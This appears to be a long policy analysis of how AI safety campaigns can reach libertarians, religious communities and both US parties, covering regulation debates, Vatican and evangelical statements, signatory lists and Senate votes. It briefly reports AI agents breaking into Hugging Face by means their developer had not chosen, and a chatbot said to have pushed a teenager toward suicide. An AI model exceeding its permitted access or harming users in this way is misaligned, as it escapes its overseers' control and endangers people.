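The last argument for caution is that AI could increase government power by letting rulers depend on fewer people's cooperation. A ruler needs many informers to watch everyone and obedient soldiers to crush a protest. AI could do much of the watching and perhaps some of the fighting. People who already fear the state have good reason to take this argument seriously.

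The argument best supports limits on how governments use AI. It is much weaker support for government control of AI companies, which would give officials influence over the technology people are being warned about. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes what Londoño sees as an example of such influence. A White House executive order set up a supposedly voluntary process for evaluating advanced models. When Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't enforce that rule, so it shut the models down for weeks. Londoño says the government gave only verbal evidence of the danger and published no standard that would make a model safe to release. He calls the result "a licensing system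 in disguise" and thinks it is worse in some ways than an open licensing system.

### The free-market replies

Free-market writers make four main objections to safety rules. The first is regulatory capture, the worry behind Bannon's talk of a "moat." Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* argues that Sam Altman can easily favor licenses because OpenAI already has billions of dollars behind it, while new competitors would struggle with the cost. *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues for standards that grow out of experience. Liability avoids part of this objection because it creates no agency to capture, though compulsory insurance would still burden small companies more.

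Like the accelerationists, these writers count the benefits people would lose. Cato Institute's *Why AI overregulation could kill world's next tech revolution* cites optimistic forecasts that AI could raise economic output by 8% or even 15%. An essay in Law & Liberty argues that AI may help against dangers such as climate change and asteroids. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* adds that investors retreat when they can't predict the rules, as the historian Robert Higgs argued they did in the late 1930s. That is a reason to have few, stable rules, and arguably a clear statute instead of decisions like the one on Fable.

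Weil answers that strict liability discourages a product only when its risks exceed its expected benefits, but that is true only if the developer receives all the benefits. Suppose a system would bring society $10 billion in benefits, including $3 billion for its developer, and would cause an expected $5 billion of harm to others. Society would gain $5 billion from its release, but a developer that paid for all the harm would lose $2 billion, so it would not release the system. Weil would fix this with grants, tax credits or prizes for the beneficial uses, which few libertarians would welcome.

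A third objection is that nobody knows enough about future harms to regulate them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation," under which people may try new technologies by default and governments respond to harms that actually occur. Frazier (2026) complains in *The AI Future* that debate about doom and utopia distracts legislators from practical work such as retraining and procurement, and he wants pilot programs and laws that expire unless renewed. Broughel warns in *Rules for Robots* against "Pascal's mugging," in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss seems to justify any sacrifice. The Advocates' *Freedom First* puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom.

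Under the rights argument, if releasing a dangerous system is itself an act against other people, the developer should have the burden of showing that it is safe. Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that waiting for proof can take too long when something grows exponentially. They cite epidemiologists who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 as less prevalent than the flu. The comparison supports preparing early, but scientists could already count COVID-19 cases, which they can't do for an extinction that hasn't happened.

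The fourth objection, like the accelerationists' worry about censorship, is that a state with power over AI would be more dangerous than AI itself. Londoño expects officials to punish companies they dislike. The Fable episode gives this concern more weight than it had as a prediction. The objection applies most to rules that let officials approve or block each model at their discretion, and much less to lawsuits decided by juries.

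### Where the exchange stands

Many of these writers accept that AI is dangerous. Stout (2026) takes the risk for granted in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* and asks exactly where it arises, so that a rule can address that point without covering everything called AI. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks, with published reasons and a right of appeal. According to Wiblin, Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously but prefers technical defenses and private governance to heavy regulation. A more frightening message would probably achieve little with people like Ball, because their disagreement is about the remedy.

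Some on the right go further. In *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous*, Thayer, of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, calls inaction "a very risky gamble" and supports clear rules on transparency and accountability.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to act before a disaster or learn from one. Free-market writers trust trial and error, which works when people survive the errors. Weil's near-miss damages are meant to preserve trial and error while charging companies for errors that could have been fatal. The free-market objections described here mostly concern licensing rather than his proposal.

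There are limits to what a campaign can achieve by changing its wording. A campaign for a testing law could tell libertarians that a company shouldn't risk deaths when it couldn't pay the damages, that the law would let it choose among competing testers, and that insurers and juries should see the results. Some would still reject the law because it is compulsory. If the campaign offered them voluntary audits like California's instead, it would be asking for a different law.

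There is little evidence on whether such arguments persuade anyone. Engagious recruited conservatives and liberals but no separate group of libertarians. Diffusion played its Californian participants messages about prices, jobs, accountability, safety and trust. Afterward, net support among Market Optimists rose by 8 points for privacy protections and 9 points for civil rights protections, so their views can shift. But the study had no control group, and none of the messages used arguments based on rights or insurance.

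Testing tailored messages properly on libertarians is expensive because they are a small group. If one American in ten leans libertarian, a survey of 2,000 adults would include about 200 of them, far too small a sample to detect the few points that tailoring usually adds.

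## Religious belief, human dignity and messages to faith communities

Many religious believers think people have a worth and a responsibility that nobody may trade away, and they call that worth human dignity. They would therefore object if AI systems took over people's jobs, property and decisions, even through a long series of voluntary deals. Libertarian principles give little reason to object to such a takeover. Christian leaders have been applying the idea of human dignity to AI since at least 2019, though most have paid more attention to work, children and war than to extinction.

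### The Catholic argument

The most detailed religious argument is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note comparing artificial and human intelligence. Two cardinals signed it and Pope Francis approved it, according to the USCCB's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. (The USCCB is the conference of American Catholic bishops.)

The argument begins with the belief that God created people in his own image. A person's worth therefore doesn't depend on skill, intelligence or success, and an unborn child or an unconscious patient is worth as much as anyone else. The Vatican warns against the opposite view, which it calls functionalist, that people's worth depends on what they can do. On that view, a machine that outperformed people at everything could be worth more than they are.

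The second premise is that only a person can be a moral agent, someone who chooses freely and answers for the consequences. The Vatican bases most of its limits on AI on this premise. It says that someone must be responsible at every stage of a decision that involves AI, and that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being, because machines have no capacity for moral judgment. It also says that no one should be denied the chance to change because of how an algorithm scored their past behavior.

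These limits apply even when the technology works. On the Vatican's reasoning, an autonomous weapon would be wrong even if it killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do, because no person would have judged each killing. Rule by a kind superintelligence would be wrong for a similar reason. Believers can therefore oppose a gradual loss of human control on grounds of dignity, but the idea of dignity doesn't help them estimate how likely such a loss is.

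The Vatican addresses catastrophe briefly, in a passage on war. It says the fear that AI could threaten the survival of humanity "demands serious attention," then calls misuse by people with malicious intentions the "more immediate and pressing concern." Campaigners count misuse among the routes to catastrophe, so their position is closer to the Vatican's than it may sound. In an earlier passage, the Vatican also accepts that people's control over AI may diminish as systems learn more independently.

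Other parts of the note are less helpful to campaigners. It stresses that AI is a tool, "a pale reflection of humanity" that ultimately pursues goals people have given it. A Catholic who remembers only this could reasonably conclude that AI will never act against its makers. A speaker could point out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also pursuing a task their developer had given them, but by means the developer had not chosen.

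A later passage concerns idolatry, the worship of something people have made in place of God. The Vatican thinks AI may be a more seductive idol than a statue because it can at least seem to speak, and it warns that people who treat AI as a being greater than themselves end up enslaved to their own work. The fear has some basis in the industry's own behavior. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, famously encouraged colleagues to chant "feel the AGI" at company gatherings, as Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, recalls. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any task.)

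### Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has made AI a central subject of his papacy. He took his name partly because Leo XIII was pope during the Industrial Revolution. In 1891 Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a formal letter to the whole Church) on the rights of workers. Leo XIV's first encyclical is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence." He signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

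The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says the encyclical makes AI ethics a religious imperative, as Pope Francis did with climate change. The USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) quotes a description of Christianity's most original contribution to the debate as the conviction that people "always transcend the sum of their achievements." *Antiqua et Nova* made the same argument against functionalism, but the encyclical carries a pope's own signature. By linking the encyclical to *Rerum Novarum*, Leo also presented AI primarily as a labor question, which will probably be an easier starting point for a Catholic parish than rogue agents.

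Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation at the Vatican. His presence may reassure people who want the Church to understand the technology, but a Catholic who distrusts AI companies could wonder why he was there.

### Evangelicals and Southern Baptists

Evangelical Protestants also start from the image of God. In April 2019, more than 60 evangelical leaders signed a statement of principles on AI organized by the Southern Baptists' ethics commission. Russell Moore, a leading signer, said that no issues kept him awake at night like those around technology and AI. He wanted the church to insist on uses of AI consistent with the truth that all people "possess dignity and worth" (Christianity Today (2019)). One worry at the time was that governments such as China's were using these tools against religious and ethnic minorities.

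The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in New Orleans on June 13, 2023 (Perry (2023), in *SBC passes resolutions on the Great Commission work of women*). The delegates declared that "God alone has the power to create life" and called for "the utmost care and discernment" with AI, but also welcomed its "unprecedented opportunities for advancement." The Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reports that this was believed to be the first statement on AI ethics from a major denomination. The resolution focuses on what it means to be human, so it gives campaigners a shared starting point but no position on testing or treaties. In 2026 the delegates affirmed the importance of meeting for church in person amid the growth of technology, according to the Baptist Messenger (2026).

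The evangelical document closest to the concerns of AI safety groups is an open letter to President Trump dated May 21, 2025. Its lead signers were Johnnie Moore, who served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez, who spoke at his first inauguration. The head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed. The text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025).

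The signers want powerful tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control." They ask Trump to set up an advisory council that includes people of faith to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They also say that America must win the AI race and that they don't want the AI revolution to slow down.

The letter never mentions dignity. It supports its warning with remarks by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, and with the claim that virtually all religions warn against a world without work or guardrails. Its theology mostly concerns Trump, who it says leads the world "by Divine Providence." A pastor preaching on loss of control would find more religious reasoning in *Antiqua et Nova*, though the letter takes the firmer position.

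### Jewish, Muslim and interfaith statements

Jews share the belief from Genesis that God made people in his image, and Jewish law puts saving a life above almost every other commandment. A rabbi could argue directly for precaution from Deuteronomy 22:8, which requires anyone who builds a house to put a railing around the roof so that nobody falls. The builder has to act before an accident happens, which answers the free-market view that governments should wait for harm.

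Muslims ground human dignity in the Quran, which teaches that God honored the children of Adam (17:70) and made people stewards of the earth (2:30). A steward looks after what belongs to someone else and has no right to gamble with it. In January 2023 Muslim and Jewish representatives joined the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that a Vatican academy had launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM among the first signers. The principles, which include transparency, inclusion and reliability, would apply as readily to a hiring program as to a dangerous system, and they don't cover catastrophe.

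In November 2025 a broader group urged congressional leaders not to block state AI laws, in a letter hosted by the secular advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). The signers included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, 19 rabbis and a member of a Buddhist initiative on AI. "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," they wrote. They asked for protection for children, workers and victims of fake intimate images. The National Association of Evangelicals had opposed an earlier moratorium on state laws, arguing that God made people, not machines, in his image.

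The table compares the three most detailed texts.

| Danger | Vatican, January 2025 | Evangelical letter, May 2025 | Interfaith letter, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Warns against valuing people by what they can do | Cites a forecast of mass unemployment | Wants protection from opaque, exploitative algorithms |
| Children | Fears that chatbots will teach them to treat people as services | Not mentioned | Wants protection from predatory products |
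| War | Wants a ban on weapons that choose to kill | Asks only that "nefarious actors" be stopped | Not mentioned |
| Worship of AI | Calls it idolatry | Raises "theological and ethical questions" | Rejects it in one sentence |
| Loss of control | Takes it seriously but puts misuse first | Opposes machines nobody can control | Not mentioned |

A campaigner can accurately tell a congregation that "faith leaders" are worried about AI. The claim that they are worried about catastrophe would have to rely on the first two texts, and neither supports a pause.

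### Whether religious people worry more about AI

These texts show what leaders think, and church members often disagree with their leaders. The major polls on AI reveal little about members' views because they usually divide people by party or age, as Fox News did with its May 2026 results. Rafe and colleagues also left religion out of the traits they used to predict which segment a person belonged to.

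Even a poll that found churchgoers more worried might not show that religion was the reason, because the difference could come from age. In the Fox poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over thought it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 69% of those under 30. Suppose for simplicity that everyone belongs to one of those two age groups, that religion makes no difference within either group, and that half of churchgoers but only a fifth of other people are 65 or over. Then 76.5% of churchgoers and 72% of other people would call regulation urgent, a 4.5-point gap due entirely to age.

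Researchers can deal with this by comparing churchgoers with other people of the same age, sex, education, region and party. It is harder to decide whether they should also adjust for ideology. Castelo and Ward found that socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI, and many churchgoers are socially conservative. But if their faith helped to make them conservative, adjusting for ideology would remove part of the effect of faith. Reporting the gap with and without that adjustment is the most informative approach.

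The survey would also need to separate discomfort with the technology from fear of a disaster. A believer may dislike a chatbot that hears confessions because it seems unnatural, and perceived unnaturalness helped predict which uses of AI people rejected in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues. But she may feel this way without believing that AI could escape human control. A general question about concern would group her with someone who is very worried about engineered pandemics.

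### How far religious messages change opinions

Many campaigners hope that clergy can persuade people whom scientists can't, and there are good theoretical reasons to expect this. Believers may follow their pastor to fit in with their community, as partisans follow their party's cues, or they may take a pastor's support as a sign that a policy is decent. Clergy also promise rewards and punishments that no experiment can disprove.

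Political scientists have tested the idea by reanalyzing the original data from 43 experiments using the same method for each. The experiments covered issues such as immigration, foreign aid, climate change and same-sex marriage, and nearly all used Christian or Muslim messages. The researchers put every result on a scale from 0 to 100 and made three comparisons.

| Comparison | Number of estimates | Average effect (points) | Standard error | Spread of true effects (standard deviation) |
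|---|---|---|---|---|
| A religious message and no message, or an unrelated one | 36 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| A religious message and a similar secular one | 14 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| A policy with and without a religious leader's endorsement | 8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

All three averages are about one point, and none differs clearly from zero. The summaries of the original papers suggest a larger effect, since 64% of them claimed a positive one.

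Effects varied widely between experiments. Messages moved opinion by 8 to 11 points in experiments in Egypt, Nigeria and India, but backfired in some other experiments. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the average and spread in the table's first row, about one religious message in seven moves opinion by more than 5 points, and more than a third move it the wrong way. The researchers could not confidently explain the differences. Messages that resembled real sermons or broadcasts did about 3 points better than artificial ones, but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the results.

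Believers were not noticeably easier to persuade than other people. Two of the 22 comparisons between members of the religion in question and non-members were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. Very religious members responded much like less religious ones, with one significant difference in 44 comparisons. This is a serious problem for tailoring by faith, which is worthwhile only if a religious message works better on believers than a secular one does.

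Suppose our campaign has a general letter that raises support for the testing law by 3 points, and a bishop offers to rewrite it around the image of God. The pooled results suggest that his version would raise support by about 4 points, give or take 2, and by about as much among people outside his church. The rewriting costs little and probably does no harm, but the campaign shouldn't expect it to win over a group that the general letter can't.

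AI might be an exception, because fewer people have made up their minds about it than about immigration or same-sex marriage. The pooled experiments also tested brief exposure to a message, whereas a priest can return to a subject for years. Clergy may have more influence on how much attention people give AI than on their opinions of it, for instance by persuading a congregation to write to its senator. The experiments measured attitudes, so they can't show whether this is true.

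Toscano and Stone found that most voters agreed with Pope Leo's call for moral discernment, but this isn't evidence of his influence, because the voters didn't know the call was his.

### Borrowed religious language

Some believers will suspect that secular campaigners are using their faith to promote a secular message. The Future of Life Institute gave the evangelical letter to journalists, and Perrigo treats the letter as a sign of growing ties between religious groups and AI safety groups. The letter's line about smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control could have come from any of the institute's own statements. None of this shows that the institute wrote the letter, and Moore and Rodriguez had their own reputations to protect. Evangelicals had also published their principles on AI four years before the institute called for a pause, so their interest in AI did not come from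 the institute.

Imagining a message without its religious content helps show whether its argument depends on religion. The case against uncontrollable machines in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the letter would be almost the same without God. The argument in *Antiqua et Nova* would fail, because its claim that human worth doesn't depend on ability rests on God's creation of human beings.

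Secular campaigners who borrow the word "dignity" may also find that it implies commitments they don't share. The Vatican grounds dignity in the image of God and, in the next sentence, extends it to unborn children. A progressive group that supports abortion rights could easily quote the passage on autonomous weapons, but a Catholic audience would know that the same argument implies opposition to abortion.

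### End-times readings

In Revelation 13:15, an image of a beast comes to life and speaks, and those who refuse to worship it are killed. The Vatican cites the verse in its warning about idolatry but does not treat it as a prediction. Some Christians do read Revelation as predicting future events, and talking machines easily fit its description of the image.

Reading AI into end-times prophecy can lead people in opposite directions. Someone who thinks prophecy requires the disaster may see no point in lobbying against it, while someone who sees AI as the beast may want to resist it completely and have no interest in a law that only requires testing. Many Christians also expect Christ to return to a world that still has people in it, so a warning that AI could kill everyone contradicts their faith. They have no such reason to dismiss warnings of a disaster that kills millions, or of a government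 that uses AI to control who may buy and sell, which Revelation also describes. Campaigners would do better to describe large harms that humanity would survive to these listeners, and to leave prophecy to their pastors.

### Believers who welcome AI

Many religious people see AI as a gift. The signers of the evangelical letter note that Christians founded the first hospitals and universities in many countries, and that their ministries use the latest technology to reach "countless millions online globally." People who believe that salvation depends on hearing the gospel have a strong reason to want better translation software. The Vatican describes science as a way for people to work with God in perfecting creation, and it expects AI to help farmers and schools.

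Stopping AI would therefore mean giving up something these believers regard as good, so solution aversion may lead them to doubt the danger when they hear a call to stop it. The evangelical letter suggests a way around this, since its signers oppose autonomous machines that nobody can control but not tools that cure diseases. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence makes a similar distinction, though his proposed pause on other advanced AI and halt to new data centers don't. The lead signers could support the ban without changing their position, though Sanders's name might put off some of their followers.

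## Coalitions and signatory lists that cross party lines

Some of those followers may have seen a leader they trust sign a similar demand. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical letter's lead signers, later signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. So did Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Campaigners gather names like these hoping that neither party's voters will come to see AI safety as the other side's cause.

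### The case for a shared list

A Republican who hears about a proposal only from Democrats may infer that her own side opposes it. If people she trusts from both parties have signed it, she has to judge it by something other than party. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, as saying that people look to politicians "for social proof." Allen thinks Trump signals that technology executives are "the good guys," and that Republican critics such as Marsha Blackburn and Marjorie Taylor Greene signal the opposite.

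A list can do this only if voters hear about it and recognize somebody on it as one of their own. Other messages they hear can also outweigh it. If the president tells Republicans that the warnings are a fraud, a podcaster's signature may have little effect.

Lists may also influence politicians, even if few voters see them. A senator who privately worries about AI may keep quiet because he thinks his colleagues would laugh at him. A long list shows him and his colleagues that many other people share this worry. The Future of Life Institute says its statement on superintelligence "aims to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush.

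### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on October 22, 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the signers the institute most wanted people to notice. Besides Bannon, Moore and Rice, they include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama, also signed, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The release names several former officials but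 nobody then serving in Congress, so the statement was a weaker party cue than a Senate leader's endorsement would have been.

Most people who heard about the statement probably saw only a few of these names, and editors chose which ones. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) mentions Bannon in its first sentence but not in its headline, so a conservative who read only the headline could easily have taken the statement for a celebrity cause. Transformer, whose publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute, put left and right together in its headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organization, did report on the statement that week, when it had about 29,000 signatures. By July 2026 it had 71,390, which would be about one American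 in 4,800 even if all the signers were American.

The institute released a poll at the same time, in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." That overstates the result, since the other 95% presumably include people with no opinion and people who would accept rapid development under some rules.

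### How 99 senators came to vote together

In the largest cross-party vote on AI, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The margin overstates how much senators agreed, because the moratorium had come close to surviving.

Republicans planned to pass the bill without Democratic votes, using a procedure that excludes matters unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for AI and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of both the $500 million set aside for AI and $42 billion in broadband funds.

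That gave governors a financial reason to join people who objected on other grounds. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a former Trump press secretary, led a letter from 17 Republican governors. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, 40 state attorneys general also opposed the provision, as did organizations ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Megan Garcia, who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity."

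Blackburn, a Tennessee senator, wanted to protect her state's laws on children and on copying musicians' voices. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, describe the compromise she reached with Cruz, which would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some of those laws. But the exemption did not cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. According to IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, 130 organizations pointed out in a letter that this could still block state child-safety laws. Cruz wouldn't remove the phrase, so Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision.

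Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike the provision, four Republicans would give them a majority. Woolf reports that Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, and Blackburn would have been the fourth. Once the provision was certain to lose, its remaining supporters had little reason to go on record for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

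Trump's silence probably helped. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that the conservative activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Bannon's show to call their senators and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Several Trump officials backed the moratorium, and Cruz said Trump had privately praised the compromise, but Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) notes that the president said nothing specific about it. Republicans could therefore agree with Bannon without defying Trump. That ended in December 2025, when Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

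The vote is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. The blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025), by a writer who supports stronger safeguards against such risk, finds that the winning opposition had "essentially nothing to do with" his own greatest worries. The opponents cared about children, musicians, jobs and states' rights.

### Letters and bills in 2026

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute sought a fuller agreement. Conservative, progressive, religious and labor groups wrote *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its 33 principles include an off-switch for powerful systems, criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and the same conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Bannon, Rice, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America endorsed it.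 Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the institute was also spending up to $8 million on advertising in five states, which could help because few people notice a list.

In May, a letter signed by people from only one political side, more than 60 Trump allies, asked the president to have the government vet powerful AI models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter put part of Trump's base at odds with the White House. That same week, technology billionaires persuaded Trump not to sign an executive order on AI that many in Washington had expected him to sign, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The letter's signers were the kind of people Republican voters might trust, but they still lost to people with better access to the president.

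On September 15, Bernie Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, where they discussed making AI "humans first," according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026). The day before, Trump had posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX," no different from the Russia investigation and his impeachments, Solender reports. The comparison gave Republicans a reason to treat AI warnings as another Democratic attack on their president.

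Members of Congress continued to work together on narrower measures.

| Proposal | Lead Republican | Lead Democrat or ally | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation bill | Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal | Have the government test and monitor advanced AI |
| Liability bill | Josh Hawley | Chris Murphy | Make companies liable when their agents hack |
| Kill-switch bill | Nathaniel Moran | Ted Lieu | Require a shutdown switch that a person controls |
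| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte | Lori Trahan | Set comprehensive rules for AI |
| Superintelligence ban | None | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI |

The only bill in the table that would prohibit superintelligence, as the statement demanded, has no Republican leading it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) attributes it to "leading progressives." Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce it, has asked her party to put a ban and a pause at the top of "the Democratic agenda on day 1," according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That may rally Democrats, but it also identifies the ban to Republicans as a Democratic idea.

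### What experiments show

Flores, Cole and colleagues tested cross-party endorsements in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (2022), a study of 12,955 people in seven countries, including the United States. They varied who had proposed a pandemic policy. People supported a policy more when their own side's politicians proposed it than when the other side's did. Proposals from a coalition of both sides, or from nonpartisan experts, received broader support.

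This is good evidence that a joint proposal divides people less than one from a single party. But participants couldn't miss the endorsement, and no party leader called the policy a hoax, neither of which a campaign can arrange.

In their chatbot experiment, Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when people find out that someone on the other side agrees with them. Participants whose chatbot spoke for the opposing party and shared their position felt about 4 points warmer toward that party than participants whose own party's chatbot agreed with them, and they saw its position as about 11 points closer to their own. Their own opinions did not change. At least four weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect either effect.

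A signatory list can prevent a party split without changing anyone's opinion, so the lack of persuasion isn't a failure. The fading is more worrying. If the effect of learning about a list wears off as quickly as the effect of the chatbot conversations did, the effect on people who heard about the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 would have disappeared well before the next summer's polls. A campaign would have to remind people repeatedly. The comparison is loose, though, because a chatbot has no reputation and most participants were not discussing AI.

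Researchers could test the AI case directly by showing Republicans the 30-word statement with no names, with only Bannon and Beck, with only Rice, or with all three, and showing half of each group Trump's "hoax" post. If the full list raised support among people who hadn't seen the post but not among those who had, campaigners would know that a list can't offset the president's message.

### Prison reform and climate change

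The coalition behind the First Step Act, which shortened some federal prison sentences, shows how much party leaders matter. The Senate passed the bill in December 2018 by 87 votes to 12. Supporters ranged from the Koch network, which funds free-market causes, to the American Civil Liberties Union. Some Republicans called the bill soft on crime, an attack that had worked for decades, but Trump had endorsed it a month before the vote, and he signed it.

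The coalition on climate change began just as well. In 2008 the Democratic House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, and a former Republican speaker, Newt Gingrich, sat on a couch together in a television ad and agreed that the country must act. John McCain, the Republican presidential nominee that year, favored a cap on carbon emissions. Then President Obama took up the policy, and most Republicans turned against it. Only eight House Republicans voted for a cap in 2009, and the Senate never voted on the bill. By 2011 Gingrich was calling the ad the dumbest thing he had done in years.

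Prison reform also differed from climate policy in its effects on voters and industry. Shorter prison sentences took nothing away from most voters, whereas a cap on emissions would have raised energy prices, and oil and coal companies fought it. AI safety resembles climate policy in that the president opposes it and a rich industry is spending heavily against strict rules, but testing an unreleased system, like prison reform, takes nothing away from voters. Woolf cites the Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets fake intimate images made without consent, as an easier success. It passed with wide support from both parties and an endorsement from Melania Trump, but hardly anybody wanted to defend such images.

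### Whether the lists prevented a party split

A partisan gap in concern about AI opened after the Statement on Superintelligence. Pew found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned in 2025, but by June 2026, eight months after the statement's launch, Democrats were more worried. The signatory lists failed if they were meant to prevent any such gap.

The gap might have been wider without them, but national polls probably couldn't detect the difference. If one Republican in ten heard that Bannon had signed the statement, and hearing it made them 5 points more likely to be concerned, concern among all Republicans would be half a point higher. A survey with about 2,500 Republicans has a margin of error of around 2 points.

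Broad agreement between the parties existed before the lists, since the poll by Eichen and colleagues came six months before the statement. The lists therefore didn't create that agreement, though they may have helped sustain it. Republican voters also turned against Trump's position on data centers without a famous list to guide them.

The lists may have mattered more to politicians. A Republican who introduces a bill with a Democrat can point to Bannon, Beck and the evangelical leaders when a primary opponent attacks him. The lists may also have contributed to Cruz's talk of common ground after the midterms, but the election results and the Hugging Face break-in could explain it just as well.

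### What a short text leaves out

Organizers could get both Bannon and Rice to sign the Statement on Superintelligence only by leaving out what they disagree about. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, how anyone would measure public buy-in, or what to do if China ignores the ban. The institute also defines superintelligence inconsistently. Its website describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release says "most," so a system that significantly outperformed everyone at four-fifths of tasks would count only under the press release's definition.

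Signers can therefore interpret the statement differently. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures. Moore signed but also called for the rapid development of other powerful AI tools. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes it to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports Dean Ball's criticism that the statement lacks detail on implementation.

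A longer text can be harder to endorse in full. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supported only the "spirit" of the declaration's 33 principles and attached a statement asking for eight more policies, including stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection. The declaration says companies should share AI's benefits "broadly," but not whether through wages, taxes or public ownership. It also doesn't mention China, data centers or whether federal law should override state law, three of the questions that most divide its signers' audiences.

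Voting down the moratorium didn't require agreement on these questions either. Cantwell wanted a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI" while protecting consumers. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who had campaigned against the moratorium, wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with the rest left to the states.

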